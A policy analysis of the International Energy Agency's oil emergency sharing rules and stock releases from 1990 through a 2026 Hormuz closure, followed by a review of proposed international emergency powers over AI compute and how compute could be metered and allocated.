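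For five months the Board monitored the market and prepared its members to act, but released no oil. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA SNUBS BUSH ON STRATEGIC OIL* (1990) accused the agency of dawdling. The editorial called the 7% trigger arbitrary and said there had always been doubts about whether members would share their oil. The agency held that it should respond to lost supply, not high prices, and the Board saw no shortage that the market could not cover.

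On 11 January 1991, with war approaching, the Board adopted a plan to make 2.5 million barrels a day available, about four-fifths from stocks and most of the rest from lower consumption. Unlike the action of 1979, the plan set a figure for each country. Governments left the timing largely to the executive director, Helga Steeg, who would put the plan into effect by giving notice after consulting them. She did so on 17 January, the day the air campaign began, and members had 15 days to start delivering.

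Buyers took only about half of the oil that the United States and Germany offered. The Department of Energy put American sales at 17 million barrels. A committee of the agency concluded that early Allied success in the war had a decisive effect on the market and that the plan had a significant calming effect. Since both happened at once, it is hard to know how much the plan achieved. Oil & Gas Journal's *WHAT IEA HAS TOLD THE OIL MARKET* (1991) credited the agency with showing that it would use its reserves.

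American law was still designed for the sharing system, which nobody had used. It protected oil companies from antitrust claims when they helped to plan oil sharing but not when they helped to plan a stock release, so the agency could not ask American companies for their views on the 1991 plan. Congress extended the protection in 1998.

### Hurricane Katrina, Libya and Ukraine

Members agreed on four more releases between 2005 and 2022.

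| Collective action | Cause | Amount agreed | American stocks offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | War in the Gulf | 2.5 million barrels a day, including savings | 34 million barrels |
| September 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 60 million barrels | 30 million barrels |
| June 2011 | Civil war in Libya | 60 million barrels | 30 million barrels |
| March 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 62.7 million barrels | 30 million barrels |
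| April 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 120 million barrels | 60 million barrels |

Hurricane Katrina came closest to the kind of emergency that the single-country trigger was meant for. In late August 2005 it shut down about 1.4 million barrels a day of American oil production, nearly 7% of the country's consumption, and closed ports and refineries. All 26 members agreed within days to act. European countries released petrol and other refined products, and traders shipped fuel to the United States because prices there had risen. The agency did not allocate any of it. Relying on traders would have been harder in the 1970s, when most oil moved under long-term contracts. Scott estimates that trade on the spot market, where buyers purchase single cargoes, grew perhaps twentyfold between the agency's founding and 1994.

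Civil war stopped most of Libya's oil exports, about 1.5 million barrels a day, from early 2011. Saudi Arabia and other producers replaced only part of this. The IEA's members did not agree to release stocks until 23 June, about four months after the fighting began. The price of oil fell but recovered within weeks, and critics accused governments of using emergency reserves to lower prices.

In 2022 members acted before they had lost much oil. They agreed on a first release on 1 March, less than a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, because they feared that sanctions and buyers' reluctance to deal with Russia would take a large part of its exports off the market. A month later they agreed on a second release, the largest until then, and settled each country's contribution over the following days. Both decisions were unanimous. Under the sharing system, the Secretariat would have had to decide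 whether members could "reasonably be expected" to lose 7% of their supply. Russian exports held up fairly well because much of the oil went to India and China instead.

### Who supplied the oil

The 1991 plan closely followed the agency's rule that contributions depend on oil consumption. The United States contributed 45% of the total, Japan 14% and Germany 7.5%, while their shares of the participants' consumption in 1990 were roughly 45%, 14% and 7%. Norway exported far more oil than it used but contributed only 0.5%, about the same as its share of consumption. Shares based on production or imports would have been very different.

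Governments had more freedom over how to contribute. Sweden and Spain met their whole shares by cutting consumption, while the United States relied only on its stocks. France, Finland and Iceland also contributed, roughly in proportion to their consumption, although they were not members of the agency and had no votes in it.

Countries' contributions to the second release of 2022 matched their consumption less closely. The table compares some of these contributions with the countries' oil votes and their shares of members' consumption in 2023.

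| Country | Oil votes | Share of consumption | Stocks released, million barrels | Share of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42 | 43.2% | 60.6 | 50.5% |
| Japan | 14 | 7.7% | 15.0 | 12.5% |
| South Korea | 1 | 6.4% | 7.2 | 6.0% |
| Germany | 7 | 4.5% | 6.5 | 5.4% |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 3.2% | 4.4 | 3.7% |
| Canada | 4 | 5.5% | 0 | 0% |

Canada, a net exporter with no duty to hold reserves, released nothing. Other countries had to make up its share, but this explains only a small part of the extra oil from the United States and Japan. Governments seem to start from consumption when setting these contributions, then agree to give more or less than it implies.

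Korea released more oil than Germany, although it has one oil vote and Germany has seven. This mismatch would have been much harder to defend if a majority using the old votes could have required Korea to contribute that much.

### Useless or a backstop

There is good evidence that governments did not want to use the sharing system. They did not support Sweden in 1979, and in 1980 they created an informal procedure partly to avoid starting the formal one. The threshold was also too high to help with the price rises that did most of the damage. Even at its worst, the 1979 shortfall was about 0.8 million barrels a day below the group trigger.

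The United States had become particularly wary of the sharing system. GAO calculated in 1981 that the country would have to divert oil to other members in most disruptions, although the State Department disputed this for some cases. The new administration told the IEA that year that it wanted to rely on markets and stock releases and to use formal sharing only as a last resort. GAO's *U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency* (1984) reports that American officials wanted to activate the system only in a sudden and severe crisis.

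In 1981 GAO found errors in the sharing system's data and no comprehensive way for governments to settle price disputes. The US Energy and Justice departments replied that a 1980 test had shown that the system could work. GAO's *Status of U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency's Emergency Sharing System* later found progress on some of these problems, but others remained and new ones had appeared. Gottlieb argues in *Post-Hegemonic Regimes and the Prospects for International Cooperation* that Western cooperation on oil had depended on American dominance, and that attempts to rebuild it after that dominance declined were unsuccessful.

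The argument for the system as a backstop is that members cooperated more readily because it existed. A government that refused to help informally in 1980 had to consider that the country in trouble might qualify for formal help, which would be costly and very hard to stop. The informal procedure also drew heavily on the formal one, using the same emergency data, a similar measure of normal consumption and the treaty's principle that oil should sell at comparable commercial prices. *International agencies and the art of the possible*, an article on the IEA's work in 1979 and 1980, treats this sort of bargaining as a success and argues that international organisations are more useful for helping governments to agree than for making and enforcing rules.

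But a threat of formal sharing works only if governments think it might happen. It must have become less believable after 1979, when Sweden asked for help with a loss above 7% and did not receive it. The threat can explain even less about the later releases. In 2011, the loss of Libyan oil was far below 7% of members' consumption. France and Iceland joined the 1991 plan although the treaty did not bind them, so the prospect of formal sharing cannot have persuaded them.

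The treaty's other obligations probably did more to make agreement possible. Members had large reserves to release partly because the treaty required them to hold oil, and they could judge a shortage quickly because the treaty also required them to report data. GAO had criticised the programme many times, but in 1993 it still concluded that membership had benefited the United States. The IEA might have achieved most of this with the reserves and data alone, without the sharing formula.

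Reserves can postpone the decision about who should go without oil, but governments would face it again in a shortage long enough to exhaust the stocks. A release of 60 million barrels lasts a month at 2 million barrels a day. None of the disruptions from 1979 to 2022 lasted long enough to force that decision.

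## 2026: the closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and tankers almost stopped using the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. In 2025 about 20 million barrels of oil a day had gone through it, around a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. By 11 March, according to the IEA (2026), exports through the strait had fallen below 10% of their earlier level. Gulf producers had nowhere to put much of their oil and cut output by at least 10 million barrels a day. The IEA's *Sheltering From Oil Shocks* (2026) describes the loss as larger than that of 1973 or any since.

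The IEA's factsheet *Strait of Hormuz* (2026), updated that February, had called lasting disruptions unlikely but warned that closing the strait could cut off most of the world's spare production capacity, which Saudi Arabia and its neighbours hold. Those producers had replaced much of the oil lost from Iraq and Kuwait in 1990, but in 2026 they were struggling to export what they already produced.

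### The decision of 11 March

Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, called an extraordinary meeting of member governments on 10 March. The next day all 32 members agreed to make 400 million barrels available from their emergency reserves, more than double the combined total of the two releases in 2022.

IEA members agreed to release oil stocks 11 days after the war began. The treaty's own procedure can take up to 23 days, so requiring unanimity seems to have caused little delay, though a stock release is easy to agree on.

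Japan did not wait for the agency. Reuters' *IEA Tackles Iran War Oil Price Spikes with Record Stocks Release Plan* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said Japan would "act first" and start releasing oil as early as 16 March. The treaty does not prevent this, because governments control their own reserves. The members' agreement also let each government release oil on a schedule "appropriate to the national circumstances of each Member country".

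### Whether the loss reached 7%

IEA members use roughly 44 million barrels of oil a day, so the group trigger corresponds to a loss of about 3.1 million barrels a day and the 12% level to about 5.3 million. In its public statements on the crisis, the IEA does not estimate how much its members lost, but other figures allow rough calculations.

| Basis of the estimate | Loss, million barrels a day | Share of members' consumption |
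|---|---|---|
| Members' usual crude imports through Hormuz, less the 10% that might still arrive | 3.9 | 8.9% |
| Members' proportionate share of a 10 million barrel cut in world supply | 4.3 | 9.7% |
| Fall in crude imports of Japan and Korea alone, February to April | 2.9 | 6.6% |

The first row uses the factsheet's figures for 2025, when nearly 15 million barrels of crude a day passed through the strait and about 29% of it went to IEA countries. The row leaves out refined products, although Europe bought most of its imported jet fuel from the Middle East. It also leaves out replacement supplies. Saudi Arabia, for example, sent more crude by pipeline to the Red Sea and raised its Red Sea exports from 2 million to over 5 million barrels a day by early June.

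The second row follows the Secretariat's usual method when it lacks detailed emergency data. World consumption is a little over 100 million barrels a day, so a loss of 10 million is nearly 10% for every country. The import figures in the last row come from an IEA market report in *Strait of Hormuz crisis triggering record contraction of global oil inventories*. They cover only two members, and part of the fall may reflect refiners' decisions to process less oil.

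All three methods are crude, but the two that cover the whole group put the loss clearly above 7%, and Japan and Korea alone came close to that level. Whether the loss reached 12% is less clear. By June the Gulf producers had lost over 1.3 billion barrels in total, according to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026). That is 11 or 12 million barrels a day, which would raise the proportionate estimate to about 11% or slightly more.

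It is less clear whether Japan or Korea met the single-country trigger, because Article 17 counts a loss of supply only if it lowers the country's consumption, and both countries had large reserves. Japan's crude imports fell by 1.9 million barrels a day, while 7 per cent of its consumption is about 0.24 million. Korea's imports fell by 1 million barrels a day, five times its own threshold, but its energy ministry put the country's reserve at about 200 days of supply, according to EurAsian Times. On a strict reading, a country with large reserves could lose half its imports and not qualify for help until its stocks ran low.

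### No known finding

On these figures, Article 19 seems to have required the Secretariat to make a finding under the group trigger. In its statements on the crisis, the IEA mentions neither a finding nor a member's request for one, and no known source shows whether either occurred.

The Secretariat probably made no finding. A finding would have led to compulsory cuts and oil sharing unless the Board voted to stop them, and governments could hardly have hidden that. The agency instead published ten optional ways to save oil, for members and non-members alike. A request is harder to rule out, because a government could have made one privately and then not pursued it.

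The Board's 1995 request that the Secretariat take account of stock releases may explain the lack of a finding. In May the release was supplying 2.5 million barrels a day. If members lost 4.3 million barrels a day, subtracting the whole release leaves a loss of 1.8 million, or 4% of their consumption. This overstates how much the release helped members, since the oil went into a world market. The calculation also doesn't work for early March, when no oil had yet been released and the Secretariat would have had to count barrels that governments had only promised.

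Governments also had good reasons not to want a finding. Under the 7% rule, a finding would have required the United States to cut its consumption by about 1.3 million barrels a day while fighting the war. There is no evidence that this influenced the Secretariat, but no member had an obvious reason to press for compulsory cuts while stocks were plentiful.

Under the treaty, members facing a loss of 4.3 million barrels a day would have cut consumption by 3.1 million and drawn only 1.2 million from reserves. In May they were drawing about twice that much from reserves and had no common duty to cut consumption. Consumption still fell, and the IEA estimated in June that world demand in the second quarter would be almost 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier, with the worst effects in Asia and the Pacific. High prices and local shortages largely determined who used less, whereas the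 treaty would have required every member to cut by the same percentage.

### Who pledged the oil

By 15 March, members had pledged about 412 million barrels (IEA, 2026). A fuller list, which names 30 countries, put the total at 426 million (IEA, 2026). It omits Slovakia and Switzerland without explanation, although both had agreed to the release.

| Country | Oil votes | Share of members' consumption, 2023 | Pledge, million barrels | Share of pledges |
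|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42 | 43.2% | 172.2 | 40.4% |
| Japan | 14 | 7.7% | 79.8 | 18.7% |
| Canada | 4 | 5.5% | 23.6 | 5.5% |
| South Korea | 1 | 6.4% | 22.5 | 5.3% |
| Germany | 7 | 4.5% | 19.5 | 4.6% |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 3.2% | 14.0 | 3.3% |

The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* states that contributions follow oil consumption, and most of the large pledges closely fit that rule. Under that rule, the American share of 400 million barrels would have been 173 million, and the United States pledged 172.2 million. Canada, Korea, Germany and Britain were all within about 3 million barrels of their shares.

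Oil votes also match the pledges fairly well overall, mostly because of the United States, whose share of consumption is nearly the same as in 1973. They match the other countries' pledges poorly. Korea, with a seventh of Germany's oil votes, again pledged more than Germany. Türkiye has one oil vote and pledged 11.7 million barrels, while Italy has five and pledged 10 million. Hungary has none, yet it pledged 6.1 million barrels, more than the Netherlands or Australia, which have one each, and more than Mexico or Sweden, which have two each. These mismatches mattered little, because the release needed every member's agreement.

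Japan is the exception to the consumption rule. Its share would have been about 31 million barrels, but it pledged 80 million. That is closer to a share based on its 14 votes, though probably by coincidence. Japan had its own reasons to release more, since it had large reserves and normally received about 1.6 million barrels a day through the strait.

That makes it hard to treat every pledged barrel as a sacrifice for the group. Australia said its contribution would focus on its domestic market, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar. Oil released at home can still help other countries if the releasing country then imports less, but it does little for them if that country keeps importing as much as it can get.

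Canada's pledge consisted entirely of extra production. Counting production let Canada take part, unlike in the second release of 2022. But with oil at over $100 a barrel, companies might have pumped some of that oil without a request from the IEA.

China, which has no vote in the IEA, provided some of the most useful help. Between February and May, it cut its crude imports by 4.6 million barrels a day, nearly twice what the IEA release was supplying in May. China had stored large amounts of oil before the war, and its refiners and consumers also used less. It was acting in its own interest, but the cut made those barrels available to other importers.

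### From the first deliveries to November

Members in Asia and Oceania began releasing oil immediately, and those in Europe and the Americas planned to follow from the end of March. The United States expected to take about 120 days to deliver its 172 million barrels and planned to replace them with about 200 million over the next year, according to Offshore Technology (2026). The North Sea benchmark price still reached a record $144 a barrel in early April.

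Prices eased in late May and June as demand fell and the United States and Iran agreed on a ceasefire, but the fighting later resumed. The IEA's *The Middle East and Global Energy Markets* puts Gulf producers' crude exports in September at 13.9 million barrels a day, over 75% of the pre-war level, but new attacks on shipping threatened the recovery. Diesel had become especially scarce, partly because of damage to refineries in the Gulf and Russia.

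By the start of October, members had released 325 million barrels, an average of about 1.6 million a day since mid-March. On 2 October, G7 leaders promised up to 100 million barrels of diesel and other oil over four months (Xinhua, *325 mln barrels of oil released from strategic reserves*, 2026). President Trump had warned that he might ban American diesel exports if the other countries did not put more diesel on the market (Abnett and Hansen, *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*, 2026).

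If the threat persuaded the other governments, the United States got its way through its exports and did not need its 45 combined votes. One member was also threatening to withhold fuel from others during a shortage, the kind of behaviour the founders designed the sharing system to prevent.

On 7 October the IEA announced that members would complete the release as soon as possible, with diesel first. The Governing Board confirmed this on 15 October, when about 330 million barrels had reached the market and about 100 million remained, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). The rest was to include over 20 million barrels of diesel. *IEA says total oil stock release will exceed 400 million barrels* (Crellin and Landauro, 2026) reports that members would deliver it "in a timely manner consistent with national circumstances", so seven months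 into the crisis each government still decided when to release its oil.

Much of this may not have been new. Hürriyet Daily News noted that the G7 had not said whether its 100 million barrels included the 75 million then outstanding from the March target. Abnett and Hansen report that analysts and some governments questioned whether the IEA's full figure was new. The 330 million barrels already released and the 100 million to come make 430 million, only 4 million more than the 426 million that members had pledged in March. The Board's agreement therefore added very little to the total, though it may have brought some of the oil to market sooner.

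On 20 October the IEA said it was ready to coordinate a further release (Dhawa, 2026, *IEA ready to coordinate further release of emergency oil reserves*). The Board's latest known decision is its agreement of 15 October. By 13 November the agency expected the market to return to surplus before the end of the year (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover*). It forecast that supply would exceed demand by 1.7 million barrels a day in the fourth quarter, which weakened the case for another release.

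### Whether the release was large and fast enough

The first complaint was that the release was too small. Analysts had warned that even the fastest possible release could not replace the oil that normally passed through the strait, according to Nation Thailand's *IEA approves record 400 million-barrel oil release after Iran war disrupts supply*. They were right, since 400 million barrels is only 20 days of that flow. Five days after the decision, oil still cost over $100 a barrel. Birol replied that members could release more "as and if needed", according to ARY News' *IEA could release more oil stocks if needed, agency chief says* (2026). The agency has repeatedly said that a release is a short-term measure and that only reopening the strait could solve the problem.

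This is a reasonable answer about the total, but it doesn't address how quickly the oil was released. Middle East Eye pointed out in March that the agency had not said how many barrels a day members would release. In May they released 2.5 million barrels a day, which made up for about a quarter of the cut in Gulf output. That was substantial, but releases took two months to reach that rate, and the price had peaked in April. A common timetable might have brought the oil to market sooner, but members had not agreed to one, and the Board could not impose one by majority vote.

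There was also concern about how much oil would be left in reserve. *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* (Occhino, 2026) reports a federal watchdog's warning that the American reserve is ageing and shrinking and has no target size. The IEA's answer was that members' governments still held about 1.1 billion barrels, including over 200 million of diesel, according to *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels* (Xinhua, 2026). At May's rate of release, that would last more than a year, though some members would run out well before others. Governments had not yet been forced to decide which of them should go without oil, even though the disruption was the largest on record.

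## Emergency powers over compute that have been proposed

No government has given an international body emergency powers over compute, but researchers have drafted several proposals. Almost all of them are for halting powers, which would stop or limit the use of compute because an AI system is dangerous. The IEA's emergency powers are mostly sharing powers, which for compute would mean dividing a scarce supply among countries after a shock such as the loss of a major chip factory.

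### Three designs for halting

The most detailed design is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to work on AI that is much smarter than humans at every mental task. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would work partly through the chips themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only countries meeting international safety standards be allowed to import the most advanced chips. *International Institutions for Advanced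 AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) sketches four kinds of AI institution, with nuclear inspection and aviation safety among the precedents.

| | Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Pause button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Chip agreement (Belfield) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the body could order | A pause in training, or a shutdown of chips that it cannot monitor | No renewal of the licences that chips need to keep working | No exports of the newest chips to a country |
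| What would trigger the order | Worrying abilities or behaviour in a system, or a gap in monitoring | Training above a set amount of compute, or a rise in risk | Failure to meet the standards |
| Who would decide | A technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | A national regulator or treaty body, with no voting rule given | The participating states, with no voting rule given |
| How fast it would work | No waiting period | As existing licences run out | Over months or years, as old chips fall behind |
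| How to check compliance | Inspectors, cameras and a register of chips | Counters in the chips, and audits | Remote checks and audits, with inspections later |

### A treaty with two vetoes

The draft treaty bans new AI training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations (a one followed by 24 zeros) and requires approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in 2025, took about three times the permitted maximum.

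A technical body under a Director-General would monitor the permitted runs. If it saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it could pause one run or a whole class of them until it judged them safe. If delay would be a security risk, the Director-General could also change the limits immediately. The new limits would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved them.

The Council would start with two members, the United States and China. It would decide by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body. Other countries could join the treaty, and the Council could invite some of them to take part in its debates, but they could vote only if the Council made them members. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement can respond faster if few parties have to approve a change, and that no agreement would work without these two countries.

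American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve a run above the lower limit before it starts, so either country can prevent it. Once the run is under way, pausing it requires an order from the technical body, which either country can veto. Either country could therefore keep a dangerous run of its own going by itself. Under the IEP Agreement, by contrast, a government that wants to escape emergency measures needs most of the others to agree.

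Inspections have the same weakness. A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's request, but the Council can make the request only by consensus, so either of its members could block an inspection of its own territory.

The draft relies on force where the vetoes would prevent action. If there is credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence, any party may sabotage the work, seize the chips or, as a last resort, destroy them by military action. The Council reviews these actions only afterwards, and the other parties agree not to retaliate if they were necessary and proportionate. The oil treaty, by contrast, has no formal penalties. Two countries with nuclear weapons might hesitate to use this power against each other, so the draft would probably restrain smaller countries more than its two leading members.

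The treaty would also do little about a dangerous system that already exists. Companies could keep running their existing systems as long as inspectors could verify that they were not training new ones. Scher and colleagues accept that controls on running AI systems would have to be more invasive. They argued that the systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of speeding up dangerous research by themselves. Models have since become much better at such work, which makes this gap more important.

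### Permission that runs out

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose licensing each advanced chip for a fixed number of calculations. Once the chip had used them up, it would stop or slow down sharply until its owner obtained a new licence. This could work even for chips with no internet connection, because somebody could deliver the licence on a physical device. The authority would halt dangerous work by refusing to renew the licence.

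The length of the licences would determine how quickly a halt took effect. Suppose each licence covered 30 days of full use, and renewals were spread through the month. If the authority refused all renewals, about half the chips would still be running after 15 days, and the last would stop after 30. A chip that had stood idle would last longer, because each licence allows a set number of calculations rather than days. Shorter licences would make a halt faster, but any dispute or technical failure at the authority would then interrupt legitimate work sooner.

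Under this design, chips stop working unless the authority acts. The IEA's emergency measures also take effect without a vote, but only after its staff have found a shortage. Licences would run out even if nothing had gone wrong, so a deadlocked authority could cause a shutdown nobody had chosen. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that approval could be automatic in normal times, but their account of the licences has no voting rule for deciding when times are no longer normal. They do suggest that a panel of experts regularly revise the limits on compute.

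Belfield describes a related mechanism called multiparty control, in which a large training run could start only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic key. Belfield compares this to distributing a veto. The chips would enforce the unanimity rule, so any one party could prevent a run, but the mechanism would not on its own stop a run that had already started.

Belfield's main sanction would work more slowly. An international agency would set safety standards and monitor compliance, and the states that make advanced chips would refuse to sell them to countries that violated the standards. Companies need new chips regularly to stay competitive, so the refusal would hurt more as time went on. This is a reasonable way to put pressure on a government that neglects safety, but it would not help much in an emergency that lasted a week.

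Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies, without China, is the most likely outcome. China is not a member of the IEA either, but an AI agency without China would have no authority over about 15% of the computing power in the world's AI clusters, the Chinese share given in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). If the danger came from a Chinese data centre, the agency could only withhold chips that the United States and its allies already restrict.

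*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (November 2026) proposes broader emergency powers in less detail. Governments would agree on joint procedures to suspend risky experiments, halt the deployment of models and freeze flows of money. Its precedent is the emergency committee of the World Health Organization, which advises the Director-General. The Director-General can declare an international emergency and recommend measures, but governments do not have to follow them. A body with the same powers could raise an alarm quickly but could not order anyone to switch off a data centre.

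### No known plan for sharing chips

No known proposal would divide scarce chips among countries after a supply shock, and no known author cites the IEA's votes as a model for AI. This is surprising, because the supply of chips is more vulnerable than the supply of oil. About a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade went through the Strait of Hormuz before the war of 2026. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors that go into AI chips, according to Scher and colleagues.

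Researchers' choice of precedents may explain the gap. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and found that nuclear models appear to dominate proposals about catastrophic risk. Nuclear agreements are mostly meant to keep dangerous materials and weapons from spreading, so researchers who start from them have little reason to ask who should get less in a shortage.

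*International AI Institutions*, a review by the research institute LawAI, sorts proposed bodies into seven models, including emergency response and the distribution of benefits or access. The IEA combines these two, since its emergency response is to distribute oil. The review's precedents for emergency response include the WHO, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system.

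Al Ramiah and colleagues cite OPEC, the group of oil exporters that coordinates production, rather than the IEA. They propose that governments set quotas for the production of advanced chips and adjust them as risks, demand and stockpiles change. OPEC's quotas limit how much its members sell, whereas the IEA's formula determines how much oil each consuming country gets in a shortage.

The draft treaty would also let its Council cap the number of chips made each year. A cap could itself create a shortage, but the draft has no rule for how many of the permitted chips each country would be entitled to, comparable to the supply rights in the oil treaty. It would set up much of what else a sharing system needs. Countries would register every sizeable cluster, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The technical body would have to approve each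 transfer, so it would know who had chips and could influence where new ones went.

Other proposals would give poorer countries more compute in normal times. Belfield reports a French call for a "1% AI" mechanism to fund computing infrastructure in developing countries. This would be ongoing aid that would not depend on an emergency or require anyone to give up chips in a shortage.

One plan for an international project to build advanced AI, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, would weight countries' votes by how much they had invested. This resembles shareholder voting more than the IEA's oil-based votes, because a country would gain votes by paying for the project rather than by using compute.

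Few of the AI proposals weight votes, and most treat compute mainly as a security problem. This fits the pattern in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, which associates unanimity with smaller and security-related bodies and reports that commodity organisations began to weight votes after the First World War. A body that rationed chips would be more like a commodity organisation, but nobody seems to have designed one.

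### What governments have agreed

Governments have agreed to talk about AI emergencies but not to give anyone emergency powers. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. The channel lets each government warn the other but does not oblige either to halt anything.

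Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account called for AI to remain under human control.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His call started a political argument about what the framework should contain, but it did not create an agency, a trigger for emergency powers, or a power to stop or share compute.

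Six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security two weeks earlier. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed.

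Alerts and incident channels could still be useful, because a lack of information may have been a major reason European oil sharing failed in 1973. But IEA members also have binding duties in an emergency, and no government has accepted such duties for compute.

### Whether anyone can meter compute

A body that halts or shares compute has to know how much each country is using. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 technical ways to monitor compute, verify what it is used for and enforce limits, and finds that the methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. Existing rules depend on developers' own figures. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, but has no independent technical means of checking the figures.

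Some methods of monitoring compute work now if companies cooperate. Cloud providers already record how many chips a customer uses, what type they are and for how long, for billing. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. In one set of tests it was 95% accurate across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Power meters can reveal a large data centre, but they cannot by themselves distinguish AI training from other work such as climate modelling, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

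Cloud records also omit computers that companies own and run themselves, and no single provider can see all of a job that a customer splits among several. These methods could probably produce a rough national total for a country that wanted to report honestly, but they are much less reliable when a government wants to hide a training run.

Counting calculations inside the chip would be more direct. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters for this, but they are meant to help engineers find faults, and software can access them too easily for a treaty to rely on them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work had begun when Ansari wrote in April 2026, the meters would come into wide use between late 2031 and 2034. A framework agreed within Guterres's year would have to start without them.

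Scher and colleagues are slightly more optimistic. They expect secure controls to take two to five years to develop, but think governments that were already tracking existing chips could fit the controls to them in another one to two years. Until then, the draft treaty would rely on inspectors at data centres, who could start work much sooner but only at sites they knew about.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Their draft therefore lets people keep up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. A banned training run would take two years on 16 H100s.

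Smuggling could produce much larger hidden clusters. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before American authorities broke it up. At the price in the draft treaty, $160 million would buy about 5,000 H100s. If somebody linked them and they worked as efficiently as the small cluster, a banned run would take a little over two days. The IEA's emergency procedure allows up to eight days just to confirm its measures.

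Smaller hidden sites may also become more useful. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work from Google DeepMind in which researchers trained a large model with about a hundredth of the data traffic previously required. A developer could then spread one training run over several sites, each harder to detect.

Even an accurate count of compute would become a poorer measure of capability over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less. A barrel of oil, by contrast, contains about as much energy now as it did in 1974. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute required falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, after three years a run at their limit of 10<sup>24</sup> calculations could produce a system that would originally have taken 27 times as many. For this reason, they propose banning research into more efficient training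 and letting the technical body lower the limit if progress continues anyway.

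## The oil agency's rule applied to compute

A hypothetical AI agency copies the IEA's voting rule. It has 30 members with three general votes each, and it divides another 100 votes, called compute votes, among them according to how much compute each uses. All the numbers for this agency are invented.

| Member | General votes | Compute votes | Combined votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 60 | 63 |
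| B | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| Each of 20 small users | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Each of 8 members with almost no compute | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total for all 30 | 90 | 100 | 190 |

The total is the same as in the IEA's 2022 table, so a majority again needs 114 combined votes and half the members voting. Opponents with 77 votes can block it.

A cannot block a majority alone, because the other members hold 127 votes. It can block one with four small states if at least two of them have a compute vote. A and B together have 86 votes, enough to block a majority without partners. A proposal that A opposes needs the support of B and at least 24 of the other 28 members to pass.

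A would have more power in a smaller agency. If there were ten members and A still had 60 compute votes, the total would be 130 and a majority would need 78. The other nine would hold 67, so A could block a decision alone. By the formula for a lone blocker, A could do this in any agency of up to 19 members.

The real distribution of compute is more lopsided than the invented one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's performance in clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. In an agency of 30 countries, a member needs 74 compute votes to block a decision alone, so 75 would be enough. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on later Epoch AI figures, puts the American share of AI compute acquired since 2022 at 72%, and the share for the first half of 2026 at 78%. The United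 States would fall just short of a veto with 72 votes and have one with 78, and a difference of a few percentage points could easily come from the method of counting.

### When members have to vote

Suppose the agency can order every member to stop running a dangerous kind of AI system. If the order needs a majority in favour, A and B can block it by voting against it or abstaining.

If the agency copied Article 19 of the oil treaty, a finding by its staff would start the halt, which would stand unless 23 members with 114 combined votes voted to stop it. A and B together hold most of the 114 votes but are only two of the 23 members needed. Any eight members could keep the halt in force, even the eight without compute votes, who hold 24 of the 190 combined votes.

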